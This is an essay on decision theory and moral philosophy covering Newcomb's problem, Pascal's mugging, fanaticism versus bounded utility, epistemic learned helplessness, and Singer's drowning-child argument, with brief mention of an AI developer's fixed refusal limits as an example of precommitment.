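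Eva's problem is like that of the sophisticated chooser in the Allais case, who pays a dealer to take away her later options. If Eva could write her choices on a card in advance and have someone else carry them out, she would do as well as Casey. Wells answers that Casey has no such card either and doesn't need one.

Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of evidential decision theory, disputes the result. His paper *Equal opportunities in Newcomb's problem and elsewhere* argues that Wells has not described a problem in which evidential reasoners do worse than causal reasoners with the same opportunities. It identifies four problems that Wells's example could generate and argues that evidential reasoners do at least as well in each. It also presents a different case in which causal reasoners have the same opportunities as evidential reasoners but end up poorer.

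### How a seller could profit from causal reasoners

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller with two boxes. A buyer can pay $1 for one of them or buy nothing. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing the money, so he loses 25 cents on average.

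A causal reasoner buys one anyway. The seller left at most one box empty, so before deciding, the reasoner must think at least one box has a 50% or better chance of containing $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1. As soon as he has bought it, he expects it to be empty and regrets his choice.

In a second version, the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He is now certain to be 20 cents poorer than an evidential reasoner, who would refuse both offers. Like Eva, he pays to protect himself from a choice he would later make by following his own theory.

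Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, replies that a better form of causal decision theory does not permit the purchase. It requires that an option still look best at the moment of choice, given what the agent then believes about the prediction. If the buyer settles on one box, he thinks the money is probably in the other, and if he settles on buying nothing, he thinks both probably contain money. So Schwarz says he should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

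This reply depends on how unpredictable the buyer is. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the seller needs to be only slightly better than chance if she adjusts the prize. If she is right 60% of the time, she can set the prize at $2.40 instead of $3, and a simple causal reasoner will pay $1 for a box that is worth 96 cents on average. Most people are predictable enough for this, as they show when they play rock-paper-scissors. A computer program that always gives the same response to the same inputs is completely predictable to anyone who has its code. Schwarz agrees that such a buyer has no stable choice. He thinks buying nothing still seems better than buying a box, although he can understand the view that rationality gives no guidance here.

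### Rational acts and rational dispositions

Parfit gives two examples in *Reasons and Persons* that help explain why one-boxers are rich. In one, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man fears that the robber will take the gold inside and still kill the whole family, because they could identify him. So the man takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children and asks him to kill them. Threats no longer affect him, and the robber gains nothing by carrying them out. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though it makes him act irrationally.

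In the other case, a man's car breaks down in the desert at night. A stranger would drive him home for a large reward, which he could pay only after they arrived. But he never does anything he believes will be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly. Once he was home, paying would only cost him money. The stranger can tell that he wouldn't pay, and leaves him there. He would have been better off if he were disposed to keep such promises, even though keeping this one would be irrational on the self-interest theory.

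Two-boxers can say the same about Newcomb's problem. Schwarz thinks everyone agrees that, before the prediction, an agent should become a one-boxer if she can. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that a causal reasoner would even pay to commit herself, because her commitment can then still affect what the predictor puts in the box. For instance, she could sign a contract that fines her $2,000 for taking both boxes. If she made no commitment and the predictor has already acted, she should take both. On this view, the millionaires' disposition was worth having, but each of them wastes $1,000 when she acts on it.

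Some philosophers reject this separation of acts from dispositions. David Gauthier argued that in problems like Newcomb's, an agent should evaluate whole plans rather than single decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory has a similar consequence, most clearly when both boxes are transparent. In that case, evidential and causal reasoners both take everything they see, and the predictor, expecting this, leaves them only $1,000. A follower of functional decision theory usually sees $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other, and takes only the million. Schwarz describes the intuition behind the theory as the thought that this supposedly irrational choice was rational all along.

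It seems odd to call a disposition rational if everyone who has it would pay to lose it before the predictor arrives. But telling someone who can see both sums, and wants only money, to take just one seems equally odd. Parfit's distinction allows a two-boxer to admire the one-boxer's disposition without copying her choice, though it doesn't prove that one-boxing is a mistake.

### Whether the right principle is the one that wins

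An obvious way out is to adopt whichever principle leads to success. LessWrong's *Rationality is systematized winning* sums this up as "rationalists should win". On this view, people should give up any way of thinking that reliably leaves them worse off, however rational it seems.

A single success is little evidence that a decision was rational. *Decision Theory FAQ* gives an example of an irrational decision that turned out well. In 1700, the king of Sweden attacked a Russian army about ten times the size of his own and won because a blizzard blinded the Russians. Defenders of the slogan must therefore mean that good principles win on average, or that an agent can expect to win by following them. But causal and evidential theorists disagree about how to calculate what an agent can expect. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Winning isn't enough* argues that people who say taking one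 box "simply" wins have already chosen a decision theory once they define winning precisely.

*Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) extends this criticism beyond Newcomb's problem and considers four things that good performance might mean. Clifton and DiGiovanni work in AI safety, and they wrote the essay partly because they often have to choose between actions whose most important effects they will never observe.

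Good performance might mean avoiding any strategy that is certain to do worse than another, which is the standard used in money-pump arguments. Clifton and DiGiovanni accept this as a requirement, but it rules out very little. At most it shows that an agent should act as if she had some set of probabilities and utilities, but not which set. A farmer who is sure that it will never rain again and a farmer who expects a flood every spring can both satisfy it. So can someone who refuses to settle on exact probabilities, if she plans carefully.

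It might instead mean doing well in the long run. Some learning methods come close to the best possible results if the agent can try different strategies repeatedly and see how each turns out. This is valuable for someone choosing between advertisements, but much less so for someone making a decision she can't repeat. Clifton and DiGiovanni give the example of intervening on an advanced AI system to try to prevent a catastrophe. Nobody has results from past catastrophes of that kind to learn from, and a serious mistake might leave no chance to try again.

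People also recommend a method because it has worked before, but its record is useful only if whatever made it work is still present. Gut feeling may be good for judging whether to trust a new colleague and bad for choosing shares, and we can explain the difference because we know something about how people learn to read each other. Such an explanation depends on beliefs about what causes success. If those beliefs are also supported only by past success, we face Hume's problem about the next loaf of bread again.

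Finally, a principle might count as performing well if it recommends what already seems right. For example, someone might reject a theory of probability because it implies that she has no idea whether her efforts to help the distant future do more good than harm. Clifton and DiGiovanni find this puzzling in a person who judges actions by their consequences, since her efforts are no more likely to help just because she dislikes the conclusion. They are right that discomfort is not enough reason to reject the theory, but she could be giving a Moorean reply if she has better grounds for thinking her efforts worthwhile than a general feeling that helping must help.

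Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that agents also need principles they accept for reasons other than performance. One is the principle of indifference, on which someone who knows nothing about a die gives each face the same probability. Another is Occam's razor, the rule that simpler hypotheses deserve more confidence. Two others are to favour hypotheses that make our observations likely, and to defer to people who know more and reason at least as well as we do. Accepting these principles does not require realism about rationality, the view that some independent fact makes them correct. As in ethics, people can reflect on which principles they find most compelling. Where the principles do not settle a question, Clifton and DiGiovanni suspend judgement, and they admit that this may leave them with no guidance about the long-term future.

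A commenter on Clifton's essay replied that these principles are pragmatic after all. People trust Occam's razor because it has tended to lead them to true conclusions, and they would drop it if it stopped doing so. This describes how people treat their principles well. If a forecaster always preferred the simplest hypothesis and was usually wrong, we would tell her to stop.

But a record of success does not determine which principle has succeeded. Every past success of Occam's razor also fits the rule that simple hypotheses are more likely until next Tuesday and complicated ones are more likely afterwards. Rejecting this rule as needlessly complicated assumes the razor, and rejecting it because the future will resemble the past involves the circular reasoning that Hume described. The reader also defines winning as whatever tends to give better lives to all beings who care about what happens,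 with equal regard for each. This is an attractive moral view, but an egoist would define winning differently, and neither could use success to show that the other's definition was wrong.

Experience can eliminate bad principles where results come quickly and people agree on which results are good, as in weather forecasting. It can't settle Newcomb's problem, because both sides already know what would happen over a thousand rounds. Nearly all the one-boxers would be millionaires, and every two-boxer would have $1,000 more than if she had taken only the closed box.

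## Pascal's mugging: a policy of not acting on some arguments

The two sides in Newcomb's problem disagree about which calculation to use. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment about tiny chances of vast rewards, the victim accepts a calculation that favors giving his wallet to a stranger, and he hands it over. Most people who hear the story would keep the wallet, but it is hard to say which step in the reasoning is wrong.

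Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In his version, according to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Yudkowsky did not want to give in, but he could not state the rule behind his reluctance, and he asked philosophers for help.

### An offer from the Seventh Dimension

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) replaces the threat with an offer. The victim is Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued in his wager that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth believing in God. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a multiple of its contents the next day. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that such a man is honest, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal replies that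 he is carrying 10 livres, and that the man is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100.

The mugger then offers happiness instead of money. Pascal maximises expected utility and thinks two happy days are exactly twice as good as one, with no upper limit. The mugger claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to be able to grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal gives a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, or $10^{-16}$, that the man has such powers and will use them to keep his promise. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, or $10^{18}$. The expected gain from paying, in happy days, is

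$$10^{-16} \times 10^{18} - 1 = 99.$$

Pascal sees no flaw in the mugger's argument. He wonders whether he is confused about infinity, as critics of his wager have suggested, but the mugger assures him that everything in the offer is finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal's earlier remark about the 20,000 livres suggests a reply, and Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger never objects to it. If bigger promises are less credible, the mugger may gain nothing by raising his offer. Suppose the chance that he delivers $N$ happy days is 1 in $2N$. Every promise is then worth half a day on average, and Pascal should keep his wallet. But Pascal has also granted a small chance that the mugger can and will keep any promise, however large, and this chance does not obviously shrink with $N$. Pascal could treat a huge number as a sign of lying, but a promise a million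 times bigger would then have to be about a million times less credible, and it is hard to see why credibility should keep falling at that rate as $N$ grows.

Pascal could also compare the mugger's offer with other uses of his money. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison for hypotheses that combine a tiny probability with an enormous impact. Before acting on one, people should have a lower limit for the probability and an upper limit for the impact, and should look for other hypotheses whose probability times impact is just as large. This might keep Pascal from paying the first mugger he meets. But if he finds another unlikely option for which that product is larger, by his own standards he should spend the money on that. The paper leaves open how much to reduce such estimates because of worries about Pascal's mugging.

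### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the problem extends beyond expected utility theory and Pascal's unusual utility function. In its example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 99.9%. After she accepts, he offers her a hundred years with a probability of $0.999^2$. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

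| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | $10^{100}$ | about 90% |
| 693 | $10^{693}$ | just under 50% |
| 10,000 | $10^{10{,}000}$ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | $10^{50{,}000}$ | less than 1 in $10^{21}$ |

Each trade seems better than the one before because it offers ten times as much life for a very small extra risk. But after 50,000 trades, she has exchanged a guaranteed year of life for a ticket that almost certainly won't work, and she dies that night.

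Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how good such prospects are must have at least one of these properties:

- **Recklessness:** for any certain benefit and any chance above zero, however tiny, there is some finite benefit so large that the tiny chance of it is better than the certain one.
- **Timidity:** there are cases where no increase in a benefit, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
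- **Intransitivity:** the theory's ranking of prospects is not always transitive.

The proof starts with a ticket that is certain to work. If a theory is not timid, then for every ticket there is a better one that is slightly less likely to work. A finite number of these slight reductions can bring the probability down to any level above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

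This proof doesn't depend on multiplying values by probabilities, so Pascal can't avoid its conclusion just by giving up expected utility. It resembles the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, except that the probability of a benefit falls instead of the quality of each life. Someone who denies transitivity there can deny it here too, but Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to.

### Wilkinson's case for recklessness

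Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts recklessness, which it calls fanaticism. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000. A malaria charity would certainly save one life with the money. The donor could instead fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, this research might make infinitely many blissful lives possible. The chance that the donation makes the difference might be 1 in $10^{100}$. Wilkinson admits that his own intuition favours saving the life.

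Wilkinson doesn't think such intuitions deserve much trust. In studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million, and many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These studies show that people neglect chances that plainly matter, but he needs other arguments to show that a chance of 1 in $10^{100}$ matters too.

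One of them involves changing the scale of a choice. Suppose a critic thinks that a one-in-a-million chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than saving 1,000 people for certain. Wilkinson would ask her to compare the same chance with a smaller certain benefit, such as saving one person. If saving enough people at that chance would be better, her ranking reverses when every number of lives is multiplied by 1,000, which is strange if each life counts equally. If the chance is not better than even the slightest certain benefit, she has a different problem. Somewhere between one in a million and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, where no benefit at the lower one, not even saving a vast number of lives, is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

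These are real problems for the critic, but recklessness has problems too. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a one-half chance of winning 2 units of utility, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, and the gamble seems better than any prize it can give. Someone who wins a million units should therefore want to give them back and play again, and she knew before she played that she would want this whatever she won. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory leads to some gamble like this, unless it denies that one option is at least as good as another whenever it turns out at least as well in every case.

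A reckless agent must also accept something like Pascal's original wager. If a tiny chance of a long enough finite life is better than a certain benefit, then the same chance of eternal life is better too. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses an extended number system in which a 50% chance of heaven is worth half as much as heaven, so an agent can prefer a higher chance of heaven to a lower one. But any chance of heaven is still worth more than any finite good, so a mugger could persuade the agent by promising eternal life.

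### Bounded utility

Pascal could avoid paying by limiting the total value he places on happy days. If no number of extra days could be worth more than a million wallets to him, the mugger's offer is worth at most $10^{-16} \times 10^6$, or one ten-billionth of a wallet. A limit seems reasonable for the length of one person's life. It is less plausible for the number of good lives, because an additional good life must eventually count for less just because many others exist.

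Wilkinson points out that decisions can then depend on how many good lives were lived in ancient Egypt. Suppose the utility of a world in which $n$ good lives are ever lived is $n/(n+1{,}000)$, which approaches 1 as $n$ increases but never reaches it. One programme would add 100 good lives for certain. Another would have an even chance of adding 215 or none. Which programme has the higher expected utility depends on how many other good lives are ever lived, including those in the distant past.

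| Good lives in ancient Egypt | Utility of adding 100 for certain | Expected utility of an even chance of 215 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0909 | 0.0885 |
| 10,000 | 0.90991 | 0.90996 |

The certain programme is better if nobody else ever has a good life, but the gamble is better if 10,000 Egyptians did, even though neither programme makes any difference to the Egyptians. Some bounded functions avoid this result when the agent knows how many past lives there were, but Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory has a similar problem when the number is uncertain. In some cases, the theory will not prefer to create a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, because of lives that may or may not exist in another galaxy. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines this argument, and Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023) defends an argument of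 the same kind against Russell's objections.

An upper limit on utility also makes agents extremely cautious. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring someone very close to the limit, and a coin toss will give her either those years or an hour of misery. She could increase the prize to $10^{80}$ years by agreeing to make the misery one second longer. She may have to refuse, because the extra years would add almost nothing to her utility.

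An upper limit on value doesn't remove every long shot either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost sure that life was always this good. If they are right, the world is already near the maximum, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing to its value. So under such a limit, it may be better to choose a policy that helps a few people, and only if the history books are fraudulent, than one that modestly benefits everyone alive.

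### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero, and a few philosophers still defend versions of this rule. The simplest version fails because almost any outcome is improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each improbable enough for the rule to treat its probability as zero. An agent who ignored them all would see no value in an even chance of ten happy years.

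Beckstead and Thomas consider an improved rule that ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes of a gamble, except to break ties. Under this rule, with a threshold of 1 in 100,000, Pascal should keep his wallet. But if value has no upper limit, he would still give up any certain benefit for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a sufficiently large one, which seems almost as reckless. The rule is also very timid near the threshold, because it ranks a chance just below the threshold of creating $10^{80}$ good lives no higher than a chance just above it of creating one good life.

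Bradley Monton argues that people can ignore small probabilities because they live only once. Maximising expected value is a good policy for someone who faces the same gamble many times, because her average winnings will probably be close to the expected value. But Pascal would have to meet about 10 quadrillion muggers before he could expect one to keep his promise. Wilkinson finds this persuasive for choices about one's own life, but less so in ethics, where a great many people take separate gambles and some will succeed. That reply works only if the gambles are independent. Donations to positronium computing are not, because every donor loses if it is impossible.

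Christian Tarsney proposes a less demanding position, which he calls permissivism, according to an EA Forum *Summary* of his paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. On this view, an agent's preferences can be incomplete, so that she is neither fanatical nor opposed to fanaticism. Pascal could then keep his wallet without having to show that paying would be irrational, though the view gives him no reason to refuse.

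Some long shots are also reasonable to act on. The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* asks for a drink in a pub, and relies on plausible claims about humanity's long-term future instead of magic. Some people see efforts to prevent human extinction as a similar mugging. The EA Forum article argues that the case for such work is not fundamentally different from the case for voting. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but few people think someone who votes on that chance has been cheated. If Pascal wants to refuse the mugger but still vote, a rule about muggers may therefore serve him better than one about small probabilities.

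### A reputation for paying

An obvious reason for such a rule is that an agent who is known to pay will attract muggers. According to *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a post on LessWrong, an agent can solve the version with a threat by committing in advance to ignore all blackmail, since people who know this have no reason to threaten her. But Bostrom's mugger offers a reward, so a policy against blackmail does not apply to him.

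Counting the wallets Pascal would lose does not help either. By his own calculation, he gains 99 happy days on average from each mugging, so he should welcome more muggers. Their number matters only as evidence of how likely each one is to be genuine. Suppose his reputation attracts a thousand times as many liars but no more visitors from the Seventh Dimension. The chance that any given mugger is genuine falls to 1 in $10^{19}$, and a promise of $10^{18}$ days is worth only a tenth of a day. But the next mugger can promise a thousand times as much. If Pascal judges the policy by its expected utility, he will therefore reach the same conclusion as he does for a single payment.

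Pascal might do better to doubt the calculation itself. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue by having a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. The two discuss how far this would help him avoid future muggings.

Doubt is not enough if Pascal simply adds it to the calculation. Suppose he thinks there is only a 3% chance that the argument for paying is sound, and that otherwise he would lose one happy day. The expected gain is still positive:

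$$0.03 \times 99 - 0.97 \times 1 = 2$$

Beckstead and Thomas argue for a general version of this result. If an agent handles uncertainty about what is valuable by maximising expected utility, and gives recklessness any chance of being right, she must be reckless herself. Hedging fails here because one of the views she is unsure about has enormous stakes, though it works well for a parent slightly troubled by nihilism. To keep his wallet, Pascal needs a policy of giving some arguments no weight when he acts, even though he can't be certain they are wrong.

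### The reader who found every history convincing

Scott Alexander, who refused to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, defends such a policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's work of pseudohistory, and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which also seemed obviously correct, as did the rebuttals to those. After several more rounds, he tried other unorthodox writers. Some were almost as persuasive, but they contradicted one another. For example, Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. So at least some of the arguments that had convinced him were wrong.

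Alexander concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history, so he decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe. If someone insists on giving him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was completely different, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

The other writers gave Alexander little evidence about Velikovsky's claims, but a lot about his own judgement. Philosophers call evidence about the reliability of one's own reasoning higher-order evidence. Alexander's reply differs from Moore's because it relies on this kind of evidence. Moore rejected Hume's principles because he was surer that his pencil existed than that the principles were true, whereas Alexander can ignore an argument because he knows he would probably have found it convincing even if it were wrong.

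How far a convincing argument should move him depends on how often false claims convince him. Suppose he gives a strange claim a 1% chance of being true before he hears the case for it. A skilled advocate would persuade him 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. If he finds himself persuaded, the probability that the claim is true is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.009}{0.306} \approx 0.03.$$

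So he should be only about 3% confident, however compelling the argument feels. If false claims persuaded him 90% of the time too, he should stay at 1%. He could give the claim even odds only if false claims persuaded him less than about 1% of the time. A convincing rebuttal of similar strength would bring him from 3% back to 1%. The young Alexander went from one certainty to another, but someone who knew how easily he was persuaded would have moved only between 1% and 3%.

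### What the policy keeps out

By the same numbers, ten of a thousand such claims are true and 990 are false. Alexander would find nine of the true ones and 297 of the false ones convincing. If he ignores them all, he avoids 297 errors but misses nine truths. This is a good policy unless missing a truth is, on average, more than 33 times as bad as believing a falsehood. Missing a truth about the chronology of the Bronze Age would do most people little harm, but one of the nine truths might be that a common medical treatment kills patients.

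Alexander admits this drawback. People who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but he thinks they are also the only people who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. He also notes that in some circles, the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. His policy would protect belief in astrology there as well as it protects orthodox archaeology elsewhere. In the same way, a slaveholder could protect his beliefs by refusing to follow an argument for abolition.

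A law student who commented on the essay supports the policy with the example of *Buck v. Bell*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. Many able people found the arguments for eugenics convincing at the time, and the celebrated judges Oliver Wendell Holmes and Louis Brandeis both voted with the majority. The only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons. Someone looking for the best reasoner on the court would not have chosen Butler, but he was right. However, one case is not enough to show whether stubborn people are right more often than wrong.

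An argument also led Alexander to this policy. Hume saw that a rule against all refined reasoning undermines itself, because refined reasoning is what supports it. Alexander's rule is narrower, covering only notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and he still trusts his reason in most other cases. The case for his rule is short, draws on his repeated experience of being misled, and does not depend on archaeology, so he can accept that case without breaking the rule. But he still has to judge which subjects he is bad at, and people may be bad at that too. He suggests that some clever engineers become terrorists because no argument beyond their ability has fooled them before, so they have had no reason to distrust themselves.

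He lists Pascal's mugging among the arguments that he has never heard anyone refute coherently but that nobody he has met fully lives by. The higher-order evidence is weaker here than it was for ancient history. A second mugger could promise Pascal an even larger reward for refusing the first, but this would only show that Pascal obeys whoever promises the most, not that his calculation is unreliable. If Pascal refuses because strangers who make such promises are so often frauds, he need not be timid in general. If he would refuse even if he were certain of the probabilities and rewards, then his preferences are timid or intransitive, whatever he calls his policy, and he has to accept the drawbacks described above.

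Sometimes an agent can test a claim instead of acting on an argument or ignoring it. Alexander defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies until further trials confirm them. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) similarly argues that warning an AI agent that its reasoning is usually defective can give it a good reason to check a conclusion without giving it a good reason to abandon it. Pascal could ask the mugger for one extra happy day before handing over his wallet. Anyone who can grant 1,000 quadrillion days can also grant one, so a refusal would be further evidence of fraud.

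### Defending a view without believing it

Philosophical claims are harder to test, and experts often disagree about them, so a non-expert cannot simply defer to experts as Alexander defers to archaeologists. Barnett's *Philosophy Without Belief* considers what philosophers should do if disagreement with equally trustworthy colleagues makes it irrational to believe their own controversial views. They could avoid the irrationality by giving up those beliefs, but it seems that they could then no longer defend the views sincerely.

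Barnett proposes that a philosopher should set aside what other philosophers think while she works out her view, and defend whatever then seems right to her. She should still take their disagreement into account when she decides what to believe, all things considered. He gives the example of a team of five people who each try to solve a logic problem and then vote on the answer. Vi is right 90% of the time, the others are right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. Vi votes first, against the answer the second player has reached. The second player should now think her own answer has only a 25% chance of being right. But if everyone copies Vi, the team will be right 90% of the time, whereas if they all vote for their own answers, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. The second player therefore helps the team by voting for an answer she thinks is probably wrong.

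Similarly, a philosopher could defend recklessness in print without believing it, and still refuse to give a mugger her wallet. This would also reduce the downside of Alexander's policy, because a true argument can still gain support if specialists continue to develop and criticise strange arguments while most people ignore them. But Barnett's proposal doesn't cover how the philosopher should act when she meets a mugger. She has to decide that using her considered belief, and if she relies on expected utility, even a 3% chance that she ought to pay can be enough reason to do so.

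### Commitments that arguments may not override

An agent can also decide in advance that no argument will make her do certain things. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude AI models, published in January 2026, contains a short list of such limits, including a ban on helping anyone create weapons that could cause mass casualties. If an argument for crossing a limit seems compelling, even one Claude thought of itself, Claude may admit that it is plausible but should still refuse. Anthropic reasons that the stakes are so high, or real exceptions so rare, that refusing reliably is better than judging each case separately. The limits restrict Claude's own actions and don't give it goals to pursue, so it can always respect all of them by refusing. Anthropic concedes that Claude may face situations where a limit seems, or even is, wrong.

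Pascal could make a similar commitment never to give money to strangers in return for promises he can't check. He should decide this before he meets a mugger, since he might make an exception during the conversation only because the mugger is persuasive. He can still discuss the argument afterwards and change the rule if he learns something he would have thought relevant beforehand. The commitment does little harm because, if the mugger is lying, nobody is worse off when Pascal keeps his wallet. But if a person refuses in advance to hear any argument for giving money to charity, and the argument is sound, her refusal leaves other people worse off.

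## The drowning child: accepting an argument and not living by it

The best-known argument for giving money to charity comes from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. It does not rely on vast rewards or tiny probabilities. Many readers can find nothing wrong with it but go on spending their money as before.

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries who spent money on luxuries instead of famine relief were doing wrong. He wrote it in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost about £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. Britain had given less than £15 million, though it had already spent more than £275 million on developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner.

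### The pond and the suit

Singer assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. He then adds a principle, which he states in two versions:

- **Strong version:** if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
- **Moderate version:** if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.

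To illustrate the moderate version, Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, although it will muddy his clothes. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, Singer (1997) reports that when he puts a similar case to his students, they all agree that they would have to save the child.

On the strong version, people should keep giving until another gift would hurt them and their families about as much as it would help a refugee. On the moderate version, they can stop earlier, when they would have to give up something morally significant. Singer does not think new clothes bought only to look well dressed are morally significant, so both versions rule out buying them while people starve.

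Suppose that a new suit costs as much as a charity needs to save one child's life, and that wading into the pond would ruin a suit of the same price. Then these three claims cannot all be true:

1. It is wrong to let the nearby child drown to save a suit.
2. It is not wrong to buy a suit instead of paying to save a distant child.
3. There is no morally relevant difference between the two choices.

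Singer rejects claim 2. Hardly anyone rejects claim 1, so people who want to keep claim 2 usually look for a difference.

The refugees are farther away than the drowning child. Singer grants that we may know better how to help someone nearby, but he thinks relief organisations have largely removed that advantage, and he sees no other reason why distance should matter. Millions of other people could also help the refugees, but a passer-by would not be excused from saving the child just because other people were standing around the pond doing nothing. Singer also considers someone who reasons that £5 from everyone would be enough, so she need not give more than £5. Her conclusion would follow if everyone else were giving £5, but they are not.

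A more promising difference is that drowning children are rare. Someone who saves the child in the pond can then get on with her life, but a donor who saves a distant child could save another for the same sum, and then another.

### Whether the conclusion demands too much

Singer accepts that, as the world is, his argument implies that we ought to work full time to relieve great suffering. Many philosophers think no correct moral view could require so much, and call this the demandingness objection. They usually aim it at consequentialism, the view that people must always do whatever has the best overall consequences, but it also applies to Singer's strong principle.

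Bernard Williams made a related complaint in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). He thought people build their lives around projects and commitments, and that it is absurd to expect them to set these aside whenever other people's interests add up to more. In "Moral Saints" (1982), Susan Wolf pointed out that someone who spends all her time feeding the hungry is not reading novels, playing the oboe or improving her tennis. Wolf found such a life strangely barren and did not want it for herself or for the people she loved.

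Sobel, in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007), replies with the case of Joe and Sally. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of his. Consequentialism requires Joe to give it to her, and the objection is that he would lose too much. But under a morality that lets Joe refuse, Sally loses her life. If only the size of the loss mattered, she would have the stronger complaint.

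People who make the objection do not count Sally's loss in this way, so they must already believe that the losses a morality requires people to bear count for more than the losses it allows them to suffer. A consequentialist denies this, so they are assuming part of what they need to prove. Sobel considers several ways to repair the objection. For example, someone might complain that consequentialism never gives her a break, but people who are starving don't get a break either.

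Most people also don't think that a moral requirement is unreasonable whenever it involves a great sacrifice. They agree that Sally may not kidnap Joe and take his kidney, even though she will die without it. *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality*, a 2015 paper, separates the complaint about sacrifice from the complaint that consequentialism makes us as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. If Sobel is right, the demandingness objection depends on something like the second complaint.

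But that complaint does not help defend the suit. Someone who walks past the pond also only fails to prevent a death, and nearly everyone thinks she acts wrongly. A defender of claim 2 could say instead that there is a limit to what a person must sacrifice for strangers over her lifetime, perhaps a tenth of her income. This would explain why she must wade into the pond but need not give until she is poor. But if she has never given anything, she is far below the limit, so the limit does not excuse her first suit.

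A Moorean could also insist that she is surer that Joe may keep his kidney than of any theory that implies he may not. Sobel argues only that defenders of this judgement cannot explain it by the size of Joe's sacrifice alone, but Braddock (2013), in *Defusing the demandingness objection*, tries to discredit such judgements by arguing that their causes are unreliable. Self-interest may be one such cause, since most philosophers are well off by world standards.

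Scalar consequentialism is another way to soften Singer's conclusion. The philosopher Tyler John and the podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, discuss it in Clearer Thinking's *Trying to convince Spencer to be a utilitarian* (2025). On this view, actions are only better or worse, and no line separates right from wrong. Giving the money is then better than buying the suit, but nobody has to do it. However, saving the child in the pond is also merely better than letting her drown, so this view gives up claim 1 as well.

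### Three people who buy the suit

Anna, Ben and Carol have all read Singer, and each of them buys the suit. Anna thinks one of his premises is false. Ben accepts the conclusion and thinks he ought to give the money away, but he wants the suit and gives in. Carol accepts that buying the suit is morally wrong, but she doesn't think that settles what she should do.

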